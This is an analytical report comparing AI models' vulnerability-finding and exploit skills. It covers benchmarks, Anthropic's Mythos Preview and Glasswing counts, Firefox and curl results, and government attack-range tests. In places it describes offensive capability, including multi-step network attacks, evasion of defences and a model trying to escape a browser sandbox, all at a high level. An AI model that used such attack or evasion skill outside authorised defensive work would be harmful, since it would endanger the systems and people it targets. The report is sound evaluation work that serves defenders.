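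| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 32.0% | 16.8% | 75.9% |

GPT-5.5 was by far the best of the four at building exploits and the least accurate at judging code. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the test conditions were very different. ExploitGym gave the models tools and two hours, while AWS allowed a single response. Still, anyone who chose a code reviewer from these four by their ExploitGym ranking would have picked the worst one by this measure.

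The error rates are probably much higher than a customer would see on ordinary code. AWS built the samples by testing drafts against leading models and throwing out those the models judged correctly too easily. It also gave the models no tools, though it doubts that tools would solve the problem. A model with tools could prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it, but a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the code is safe.

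AWS sells access to AI models, but the benchmark doesn't obviously favor its own model, Nova 2 Lite, which flagged 45.2% of safe code and missed 15.5% of real flaws under the stricter prompt. Claude Opus 5, the newest Anthropic model in the results, had the highest accuracy at 79.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9%, lower than the older GPT-5.4. The published table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

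Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, launched a Cyber Index the same month that covers more of a code reviewer's job. It combines three tests:

- CWE-Bench-AA has 120 tasks in which the model must find a flaw in a described area of a program and patch it without breaking legitimate functions.
- DeepsecBench-AA compares the model's findings with a list that experts have confirmed.
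- CyberGym-E2E-AA has 131 tasks in which the model must find, reproduce and patch memory errors.

No task requires a working exploit. The first test comes from Collinear AI and the second from the web-hosting company Vercel, and both companies keep their questions private. The third comes from researchers at Berkeley. The index also reports cost per task and counts the tasks that a model's safeguards blocked, which matters to a customer who will use the model with those safeguards on. Artificial Analysis updates its leaderboard with newer models, but the launch version covers only work on source code, so a buyer couldn't judge from a good result whether the model can investigate a break-in.

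### 517 alarms for 18 flaws

Real software also differs from the AWS test in that most of it is sound. Suppose a company has 10,000 functions (small units of code), 20 of which are vulnerable. It buys a tool that flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 5% of sound ones. The tool flags 18 of the 20 vulnerable functions and 499 of the 9,980 sound ones, so only 3.5% of its 517 alarms are real.

In general, if b is the share of functions with a flaw, r is the share of flaws the tool catches, and f is the share of sound functions it wrongly flags, then

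share of alarms that are real = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

On a test where half the functions are flawed, the same tool's alarms would be right 95% of the time. They are right less often in the real code because it contains far more sound functions that the tool can wrongly flag.

If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the team will spend about 258 hours on them, or more than 14 hours per real flaw. Reducing false alarms would help a great deal, but improving the detection rate would barely help. Even a tool that caught all 20 flaws would raise 519 alarms if it still flagged 5% of sound functions, and only 3.9% of those alarms would be real.

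| Sound functions wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Real flaws among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 517 | 18 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 118 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 28 | 18 | 64% |

A benchmark such as CyberGym, where every task contains a flaw, can't measure the false-alarm rate. Two tools with the same CyberGym score could therefore leave a security team with very different numbers of false alarms to check.

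### Three models, 121 issues, one in common

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects for vulnerabilities, with the same harness and the same process for checking results. The models produced 446 findings in total. After Echo removed duplicates, false alarms and other non-issues, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

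Those numbers add up to 143 discoveries, or about 48 per model, so on average a model missed about 60% of the issues that the three found together. Mythos found the most overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found issues that neither of the others did. A buyer can use a ranking to see which model finds the most flaws, but also needs to know whether that model will find the flaw an attacker uses. In Echo's study, any of the three models would often have missed it.

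The overlaps also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws all three models missed. If every flaw were equally easy to find and the models searched independently, the results would fit a total of about 286 flaws, with each model finding one in six and about 165 remaining undiscovered. Real flaws vary in difficulty, which would raise the estimate of the number missed, while any false alarms left among the 121 would lower it.

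Some of the disagreement may come from chance rather than from differences between the models. Japan AISI's *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find!* warns that the same model can report different flaws in response to similar requests. Mitchell mentions no repeat runs in Echo's study, so it's unclear whether two runs of Mythos would have disagreed much less than Mythos and Sol did. How a team organises the search also affects which flaws it finds. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects in which coordinating agents and agents working separately found surprisingly few of the same flaws. A company that wants to find more flaws could therefore try a second search with the same model before paying for a different model.

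The models also often exaggerated the severity of their findings. They rated 45% of the findings High or Critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after checks. GLM-5.3 rated one issue in a widely used package "Critical" and Mythos rated it "High", while Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Echo's final rating was "Low".

The search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Echo sells software-supply-chain security, so it benefits from the conclusion that finding flaws is only the start. It is withholding the names of the three projects until their maintainers can fix the flaws. This is responsible, but it prevents others from checking the results for now.

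### Where attack skill helps defenders

Attack scores still have some value to a defender. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* argues that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. OpenAI sells to defenders and so has an interest in this argument, but it is largely right for work on code. Both sides have to read unfamiliar software and work out how an input could cause harm. A model that can build exploits can also determine whether a reported flaw is real, which leaves defenders fewer alarms to investigate. Echo, for instance, sent 55 serious findings to automated exploit tests, which confirmed 31 at High severity. Anthropic also used attack skills for defense when it worked with Mozilla to find and patch flaws in Firefox.

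The evidence from direct contests is weaker. Alias Robotics, a security company, reports on 23 matches in which the same model played both attacker and defender. The attackers gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. The defenders applied a patch in 54.3% of cases, but they both applied a patch and kept the system working in only 23.9%. The difference between 28.3% and 23.9% is not statistically significant, but with only 46 team entries, the study could easily have missed a substantial difference. The matches also can't show whether a model that is better at attack than its rivals is better at defence too.

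The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine public organisations used leading AI models to search the government's published code. The teams made 407 findings and fixed all the critical ones. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time.

In one case, the models found a flaw in an automated process behind a major government digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change, and the process would run them. This might have let the outsider steal the passwords and access keys available to the process. The models also traced flaws from one service to another, which the Centre believes traditional scanners cannot do.

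This is good evidence that models with strong attack skills can help real defenders at low cost, but weaker evidence that the highest-scoring model will help most. Some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and under control, and the Centre gives no count of false alarms. It also found that many leading and near-leading models were about equally good at scanning code when the process was well designed. The best results came from breaking the work into narrow steps and having experts check anything important. The Centre warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can confirm them.

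All the code in the trial was public and had passed extensive checks before publication. The next phase will include private code, which is closer to what most companies would want a model to search.

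## What do counts of real vulnerabilities prove?

A model can't have memorised a zero-day from its training data, so a count of new flaws in real software avoids contamination. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this reason for testing on real programs in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post Anthropic published alongside the model's announcement. But someone still has to decide whether each finding is real, new and serious, and people can get very different totals from the same findings.

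### From 198 reports to "thousands"

To search a program, Carlini and colleagues put it in an isolated container with its source code and, in effect, told Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. They gave each copy of the model a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same bug. Another copy then read the reports and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial. Anthropic sorted the rest and sent the most severe to professional reviewers.

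On 7 April Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. By then the reviewers had examined 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical-severity flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

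The 89% agreement rate is a poor guide to the bugs that weren't reviewed, because the reviewers saw only the ones that looked most severe, after two rounds of filtering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" relied on just 198 reviews, but that number would be plenty if Anthropic had picked the reports at random. By the Wilson formula, the true rate of agreement would then be between about 84% and 93%.

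The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie made a related point in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They called the published examples a "highlight reel" and wanted to know how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Suppose one model raises 220 alarms to produce 198 good reports, and another raises 20,000. Reviewers who saw only the good reports could agree with 89% of the ratings in both cases, but a company that used the noisier model would spend most of its time on false alarms. (Schneier and Lie also mention that AISLE had replicated many of the examples with smaller public models.)

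Carlini and colleagues also published a smaller count that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of severity. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once each on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest tiers and a handful on the next two, and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Because both models had one try at the same targets, this is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at the task. The results also show that most crashes fall far short of a successful attack.

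### From candidate to patch

In May, Anthropic launched a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software. The largest number on it is the count of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any checks.

Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic then check some of the candidates. They reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic reports other candidates directly to the maintainer without this check, in some cases because the maintainer asked for all of them. A finding counts as acknowledged when the maintainer responds and as patched when the maintainer releases a fix.

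Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the May totals for all severity levels, and a post hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's text from 22 May. The November column comes from the version of the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
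| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 37,966 figure therefore counts suspected vulnerabilities, and outside firms have checked only 17% of them. Between May and November, Anthropic added almost 15,000 candidates but only about 3,500 reports, so the gap between the two grew. More than 60% of the reports that maintainers have received had no outside review.

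Of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged real, only 1,862 reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates. Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many of the rest because it lacks the capacity, so thousands of flaws that experts consider real may still be unreported.

The table leaves out software that companies fix privately. In May, Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own systems, 400 of them at the internet company Cloudflare. Patrick Cornelißen (2026), who runs a German website on AI and security, points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part.

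### Why 94.2% doesn't apply to the rest

In May Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical in severity. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these, judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

This estimate was more careful than the one in April, and it shows that the April results didn't hold. If the first 198 reports were all rated high or critical, as Anthropic's practice of sending the most severe bugs suggests, at least 89% of them kept a high or critical rating after review. In the new estimate, a month and a half later, only 62.4% did. But the new estimate has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the 4,450 severe-looking candidates nobody had reviewed were as good as those already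 reviewed.

The same problem is much larger for the full list, which in November included 31,590 candidates with no outside review. These contain about 29,800 real flaws if 94.2% of them are real, but only about 15,800 if half are. The reviewed findings can't show which estimate is closer, because Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity candidates for review.

The May figures offer weak evidence that the less severe findings are at least as likely to be real. Subtracting the severe findings from the totals leaves 148 lower-rated ones that reviewers had examined, and they judged 139 of these (94%) to be real. But there were nearly 17,000 lower-rated candidates, and Anthropic may have picked unusually clear cases for review. Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would give the true rate to within about five percentage points. This would take far less work than reviewing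 all 31,590 and would largely answer Schneier and Lie's question.

### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

Even for the findings that the firms reviewed, the 94.2% is easy to misread, because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the reviewing firm considers it real. This includes flaws that someone else has already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code.

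Anthropic's reason is that the firms finish their work before the maintainer sees the report, so nobody knows yet whether the maintainer will want to fix the flaw. Anthropic also warns that the firms can make mistakes, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and has followed the project since April, questions in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. Both can happen at once because Anthropic counts a second report of a real flaw as a true positive. The rate measures how often reviewers think Claude is right, not how many *new* flaws it finds.

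Anthropic keeps a ledger of the findings that it has reported or plans to report. By November, it had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates, up from two in September. A duplicate is an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that were already known to others fall under "withdrawn", which had 419 entries. VulnCheck misread the increase in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them.

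That means rivals hadn't beaten Anthropic to 1,654 flaws, but Anthropic had been counting many flaws more than once, and some maintainers had received reports of the same flaw more than once. In October, Anthropic put the number of unverified reports it had sent to maintainers at nearly 5,000, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By 2 November, after it had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the total was 3,225. The 37,966 candidates probably include many more undetected duplicates.

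### How severe are the flaws?

Anthropic's April claim was about severe flaws, so the severity ratings matter as much as the total. In September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

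The difference could be larger across all the reports. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, so the comparison mostly leaves out reports that maintainers rejected or never answered.

Two other comparisons give similar results. In Anthropic's own May figures, reviewers upheld 62.4% of the severe ratings. In Echo's test of three models on three projects, the share of findings rated high or critical fell from 45% to 26% after checks. These studies used different software and reviewers, but in each, review removed roughly four in ten severe ratings. Reviewing a vendor's count of "high and critical" flaws would probably produce a similar drop if the count is based on the model's own ratings.

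Maintainers aren't always right either, and some may prefer to play down flaws in their own work. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic doesn't publish the factors behind each severity rating, such as those in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many security teams use. Without these factors, outsiders can't tell whether Claude misunderstood a flaw or applied a stricter standard.

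Some of the flaws are serious. One, in the wolfSSL encryption library, let an attacker forge certificates and so set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. Anthropic says that billions of devices use wolfSSL. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

VulnCheck also looked at whether attackers had used the flaws. By November it had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attacks that used two of them. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read its database. VulnCheck sees the low number of exploited flaws as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. This is weak evidence, because the project aims to fix flaws before attackers find them, so success would also keep the number low.

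### 217 fixes or 629?

In November VulnCheck reported that only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings had been fixed, and called the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date. VulnCheck took the figure of 217 from the ledger, which sorts its 7,349 entries as follows.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
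| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The first two rows add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the two records nearly match on how many flaws Anthropic reported. They differ on how many have a fix. Cornelißen explains that the 629 covers every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied, and that 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The other 412 are presumably among the 4,866.

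A publication delay could explain part of this. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update, and it may not mark an entry as fixed until then. But the dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity checked it in early September. By 2 November all of those were more than 45 days old, and the ledger still listed only 217 fixes. Either Anthropic often waits longer than 45 days or the ledger is out of date. Garrity found other mismatches in September, such as 70 CVEs in one list and 82 in another, and suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger without enough human checking.

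The 629 figure is probably the better estimate of how many reported flaws have a fix. It also shows faster recent progress, with 208 new patches between September and November, compared with the 15 VulnCheck counted. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for 412 of the patches, because the ledger doesn't list those flaws as fixed.

The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, while the 629 patches are 12.4% of the flaws that maintainers know about. Critics tend to use the smaller percentage, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported, and many candidates may not be real. Poireault overstates the results by calling 5,276 ledger entries validated flaws, although Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of its reports without outside review.

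CVE counts can also understate the number of flaws found. Eight days after the April launch, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, but only one was explicitly tied to Glasswing. That was too early to show much, since most of the flaws were still secret. One CVE can also cover many flaws, as the Firefox results show.

### 271 fixes in Firefox

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's claims comes from the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that version 150 contained fixes for 271 security bugs the model had found. Mozilla's engineers judged and fixed these bugs, so the count doesn't depend on Anthropic or its reviewers. The engineers rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

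Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The total includes the 271 found with Mythos Preview, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found internally, about a third of them also with Mythos Preview. A count of CVEs would have left out most of these bugs, because Mozilla grouped 316 of the bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

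Several of the bugs had survived for 15 or 20 years in code that both people and automated tools had tested heavily. Mozilla also saw the model repeatedly try and fail to escape the browser's sandbox through a kind of weakness that, after years of reports, Mozilla had already eliminated by changing the design.

Mozilla's engineers base a high rating on the type of crash and assume that an attacker could exploit any such bug with enough effort, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has a working exploit. They make that assumption because checking whether each bug is exploitable would take time away from fixing it.

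The model also had a lot of help. Mozilla had built its own harness, which made the model write and run a test for each suspected bug and filtered out those it couldn't reproduce. Other parts of the system removed duplicates and tracked each fix, and over 100 people contributed code. Anthropic points out that Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many bugs in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The increase can't be attributed to Mythos Preview alone, because Mozilla also greatly improved its methods between the two releases, and it credits both the methods and the better models.

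### Five flaws in curl, then 45

The results were very different at curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that a scan in May had produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug.

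Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools. He also praised those tools as a group, calling them far better than traditional code analysers. He welcomed the report's identification of about twenty other bugs, with barely any false alarms.

Curl was a hard test because Stenberg's team had already used several AI tools on it, which had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Those fixes had removed some of the easier bugs before Mythos scanned the code, so the number it found can't be compared directly with the other tools' results. The test was also small. Someone outside the project ran one scan of 176,000 lines of code, a fraction of the size of a browser.

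A larger test followed in November, after curl joined a new Anthropic service. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) offers free scans to important open-source projects whose maintainers agree to receive reports that no human has reviewed. The service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
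- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs at all
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about

These results can be used to support or to question Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2%. Only 11% of the reports described a vulnerability by curl's standard, but 91%, or 41 of 45, described a real problem in the code. A reviewer who had to decide only whether each bug was real might well have passed all 41, which would give a rate close to Anthropic's. Stenberg called the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Earlier in November, VulnCheck cited an interim count from curl, in which the team had rejected 19 of 34 reports, as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate. The team's initial verdicts on all 45 show that most of the reports it rejected as vulnerabilities still described real bugs.

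The severity ratings were also more accurate than those in Garrity's comparison. Anthropic's scanner had itself rated 44 of the 45 curl flaws low and the other medium.

The confirmation rate is low partly because curl has been raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Earlier in the year, about 43% of all vulnerability reports to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs. At that rate, about 19 of the 45 would have been ordinary bugs, but 36 were. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the new threshold and how much from the scanner.

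Mozilla defines security bugs more broadly than curl does. It gives even a harmless crash a low security rating, so some of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as security bugs in Firefox. This makes the gap between Firefox's 271 and curl's five look larger than it is, but it doesn't explain the 180 bugs that Mozilla rated high.

Curl still had flaws for the model to find, although its maturity helps to explain why each new scan finds little. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and other people and tools had clearly found many of them.

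### Why have maintainers patched so few?

Anthropic's main reply to its critics is that people can't fix flaws as fast as they are reported. In May it gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, and maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches. And many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

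There is good evidence for the last reason. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, companies used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code, while open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Mozilla needed more than 100 people for its fixes. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

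The 90-day argument has weakened over time. The 90 days had passed by late August for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have no fix. Excluding the duplicates that Anthropic has since removed would lower that percentage, but some of the 629 patches must be for newer reports, which would raise it.

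Other maintainers may have decided, like curl's, that many of the reports don't matter much. A patch doesn't prove that a bug was serious. By the time Stenberg wrote his post, curl's team had dealt with all but eleven of the bugs it confirmed, and most of those bugs weren't vulnerabilities. Patches are still a better measure than true positives, because a maintainer has at least found the problem worth fixing.

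Careful checks before reporting seem to help. Cornelißen runs a small project that also uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, and he checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He has an interest in reporting a high share, and 120 findings are much easier to check than 37,966. But his project shows that maintainers can fix a large share of the flaws AI finds.

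OSS Scanner, by contrast, delivers reports sooner by leaving maintainers to check them. Projects have to sign up for it. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs, but he is reconsidering whether curl should stay enrolled if the findings remain so trivial.

### Can outsiders check the secret findings?

Anthropic can't publish an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash instead. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.

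The document for each finding in the ledger includes the project, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. Anthropic posts the document's hash in the ledger first and publishes the document later, usually after the maintainer has had time to release a fix. Anyone can then hash the document and check the result against the ledger. If the hashes match, Anthropic hasn't changed the document since posting the hash, for example by lowering a severity rating.

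This is a real safeguard that few vendors provide when they make claims about secret results. Withdrawn findings keep their hashes and dates in the ledger, so VulnCheck was able to count them. But a hash doesn't show that a flaw is real, because a mistaken report can be hashed too. Anthropic takes each entry's date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. More than 30,000 of the 37,966 candidates aren't in the ledger, so outsiders can't check them later.

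The system also depends on Anthropic publishing the documents on time. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline with no details published. One of the best-known flaws from the April launch, in the FreeBSD operating system, was missing from the ledger, though it now appears on the dashboard. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. If that replaces the 90-day period, outsiders can check the most serious claims about two months sooner, but maintainers will have about two months less to fix the flaws.

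## Did outside tests confirm the developers' claims?

Outsiders can use hashes to check Anthropic's individual findings, but to check its broader claims about Mythos Preview, they had to use the model themselves or try to match its results without it. Their tests largely confirm that the model was a big step forward in attacking software and networks, but give much less support to the idea that no other model could have found the flaws Anthropic announced. Companies that tried the model on real software found it valuable, but mostly when skilled people used it as part of a good system.

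### Was there a large jump in attack skill?

The best outside evidence comes from AISI. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the same tests, it completed the full attack on "The Last Ones", the 32-step range, in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched this within weeks. It finished the same range in two of ten attempts and beat Mythos Preview on some capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference on the range means little. The results supported Anthropic's claim of a jump, but gave no reason to think that only Anthropic had achieved one.

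In May AISI published much better results for Mythos Preview, because it had received a newer version. According to Epoch AI, some early tests used a weaker internal version, while Anthropic gave its partners the stronger one on 7 April. AISI's first and most widely quoted result therefore understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic had announced. Some people who said GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview were right about the early version.

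The table shows how often each model finished "The Last Ones" in AISI's tests.

| Model | Results published (2026) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| The two best models to date | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

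AISI doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 went from two successes to three, but a difference of one in ten is well within chance.

Besides lacking active defences, the range is easier than a real company network because AISI gives the model network access at the start and doesn't penalise it for actions that would set off alarms. Like Anthropic, AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks. The early version's failure on "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, was just as hard to interpret, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and its skill with industrial equipment was barely tested.

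Results on AISI's shorter tasks also suggest a jump in capability. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. Even with a small token budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The tasks were by then too easy to show which model was better.

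Epoch AI tried to get around this by combining benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index is only partly independent, because it includes AISI's own results and some scores that the developers reported themselves. Mythos Preview's lead comes partly from SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic built from 405 cryptocurrency contracts that thieves had exploited. But the lead also appears on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which academics built, so Anthropic's own test can't fully explain it.

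Later models have gone further. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the early Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the leading models achieved code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Lee and Brumley found 18 for Mythos Preview in their standard runs, so testers from two governments have now seen results at about that level themselves.

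GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's newer network, which is more impressive because that target was harder. By the Wilson formula, this result is consistent with a true success rate of 76% or more.

Irregular got less even results when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's smaller tasks, Astra succeeded every time at network attack and at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets. AISI's older ranges don't test evasion, so a model can improve a great deal on them without becoming much better at avoiding detection.

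### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview, to give defenders a head start, holds only if models already on sale couldn't do the same work.

Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of Anthropic's competitor AISLE, tested that premise within days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he gave small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

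One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger take over a machine through its file-sharing service. It is the same kind of mistake as the photo viewer's caption bug. The program has about 90 bytes left for some login data but accepts up to 400. Fort gave eight models the faulty function, explained that the data came from the network, and asked whether the code had security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

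The other flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, went unnoticed for 27 years and is much subtler. It depends on a number that gets too large and wraps around, as an old car's mileage counter goes from 99,999 back to zero. Of the eight models, only OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

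Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. But his experiment left out much of the work that Mythos Preview had done. He had already selected the faulty function, whereas a real search starts with a whole program. Some of the prompts also contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound. Fort acknowledges both points and says that the results are an upper limit on how well these models would do in a fully autonomous search. He argues that a good scanning system would pick out suspicious functions and prompt the model with pointed questions anyway. He may be right, but his experiment didn't test such a system.

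False alarms were a worse problem. After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the *repaired* FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the repaired code through seven models, most of them three times, and added the results to his post. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time and Qwen3 32B was right in two of three runs, but the other five models were wrong in 12 of 13. Those five would have reported a flaw in almost any code Fort showed them, so their success on the faulty version is weak evidence that they understood it.

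None of the models built an exploit either. Fort asked them to describe one, and several gave sensible outlines. He then told them that the full attack needed over 1,000 bytes and that the flaw left room for only 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting its attack across 15 requests. None of the small models suggested this, though some proposed other ways around the limit, which Fort didn't test. He grants that this kind of invention may be what really distinguishes Mythos Preview.

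### The same flaws in whole files

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's method (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). It gave five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) the entire file containing each vulnerability and asked them to find it. Each model had eight tries per file.

Semgrep reports that no model found either flaw correctly, but its detailed results include some partial successes. In three of the 80 runs, the model's main finding was in the right function and explained part of the problem. In another 18, the model mentioned the right function but led with a different bug.

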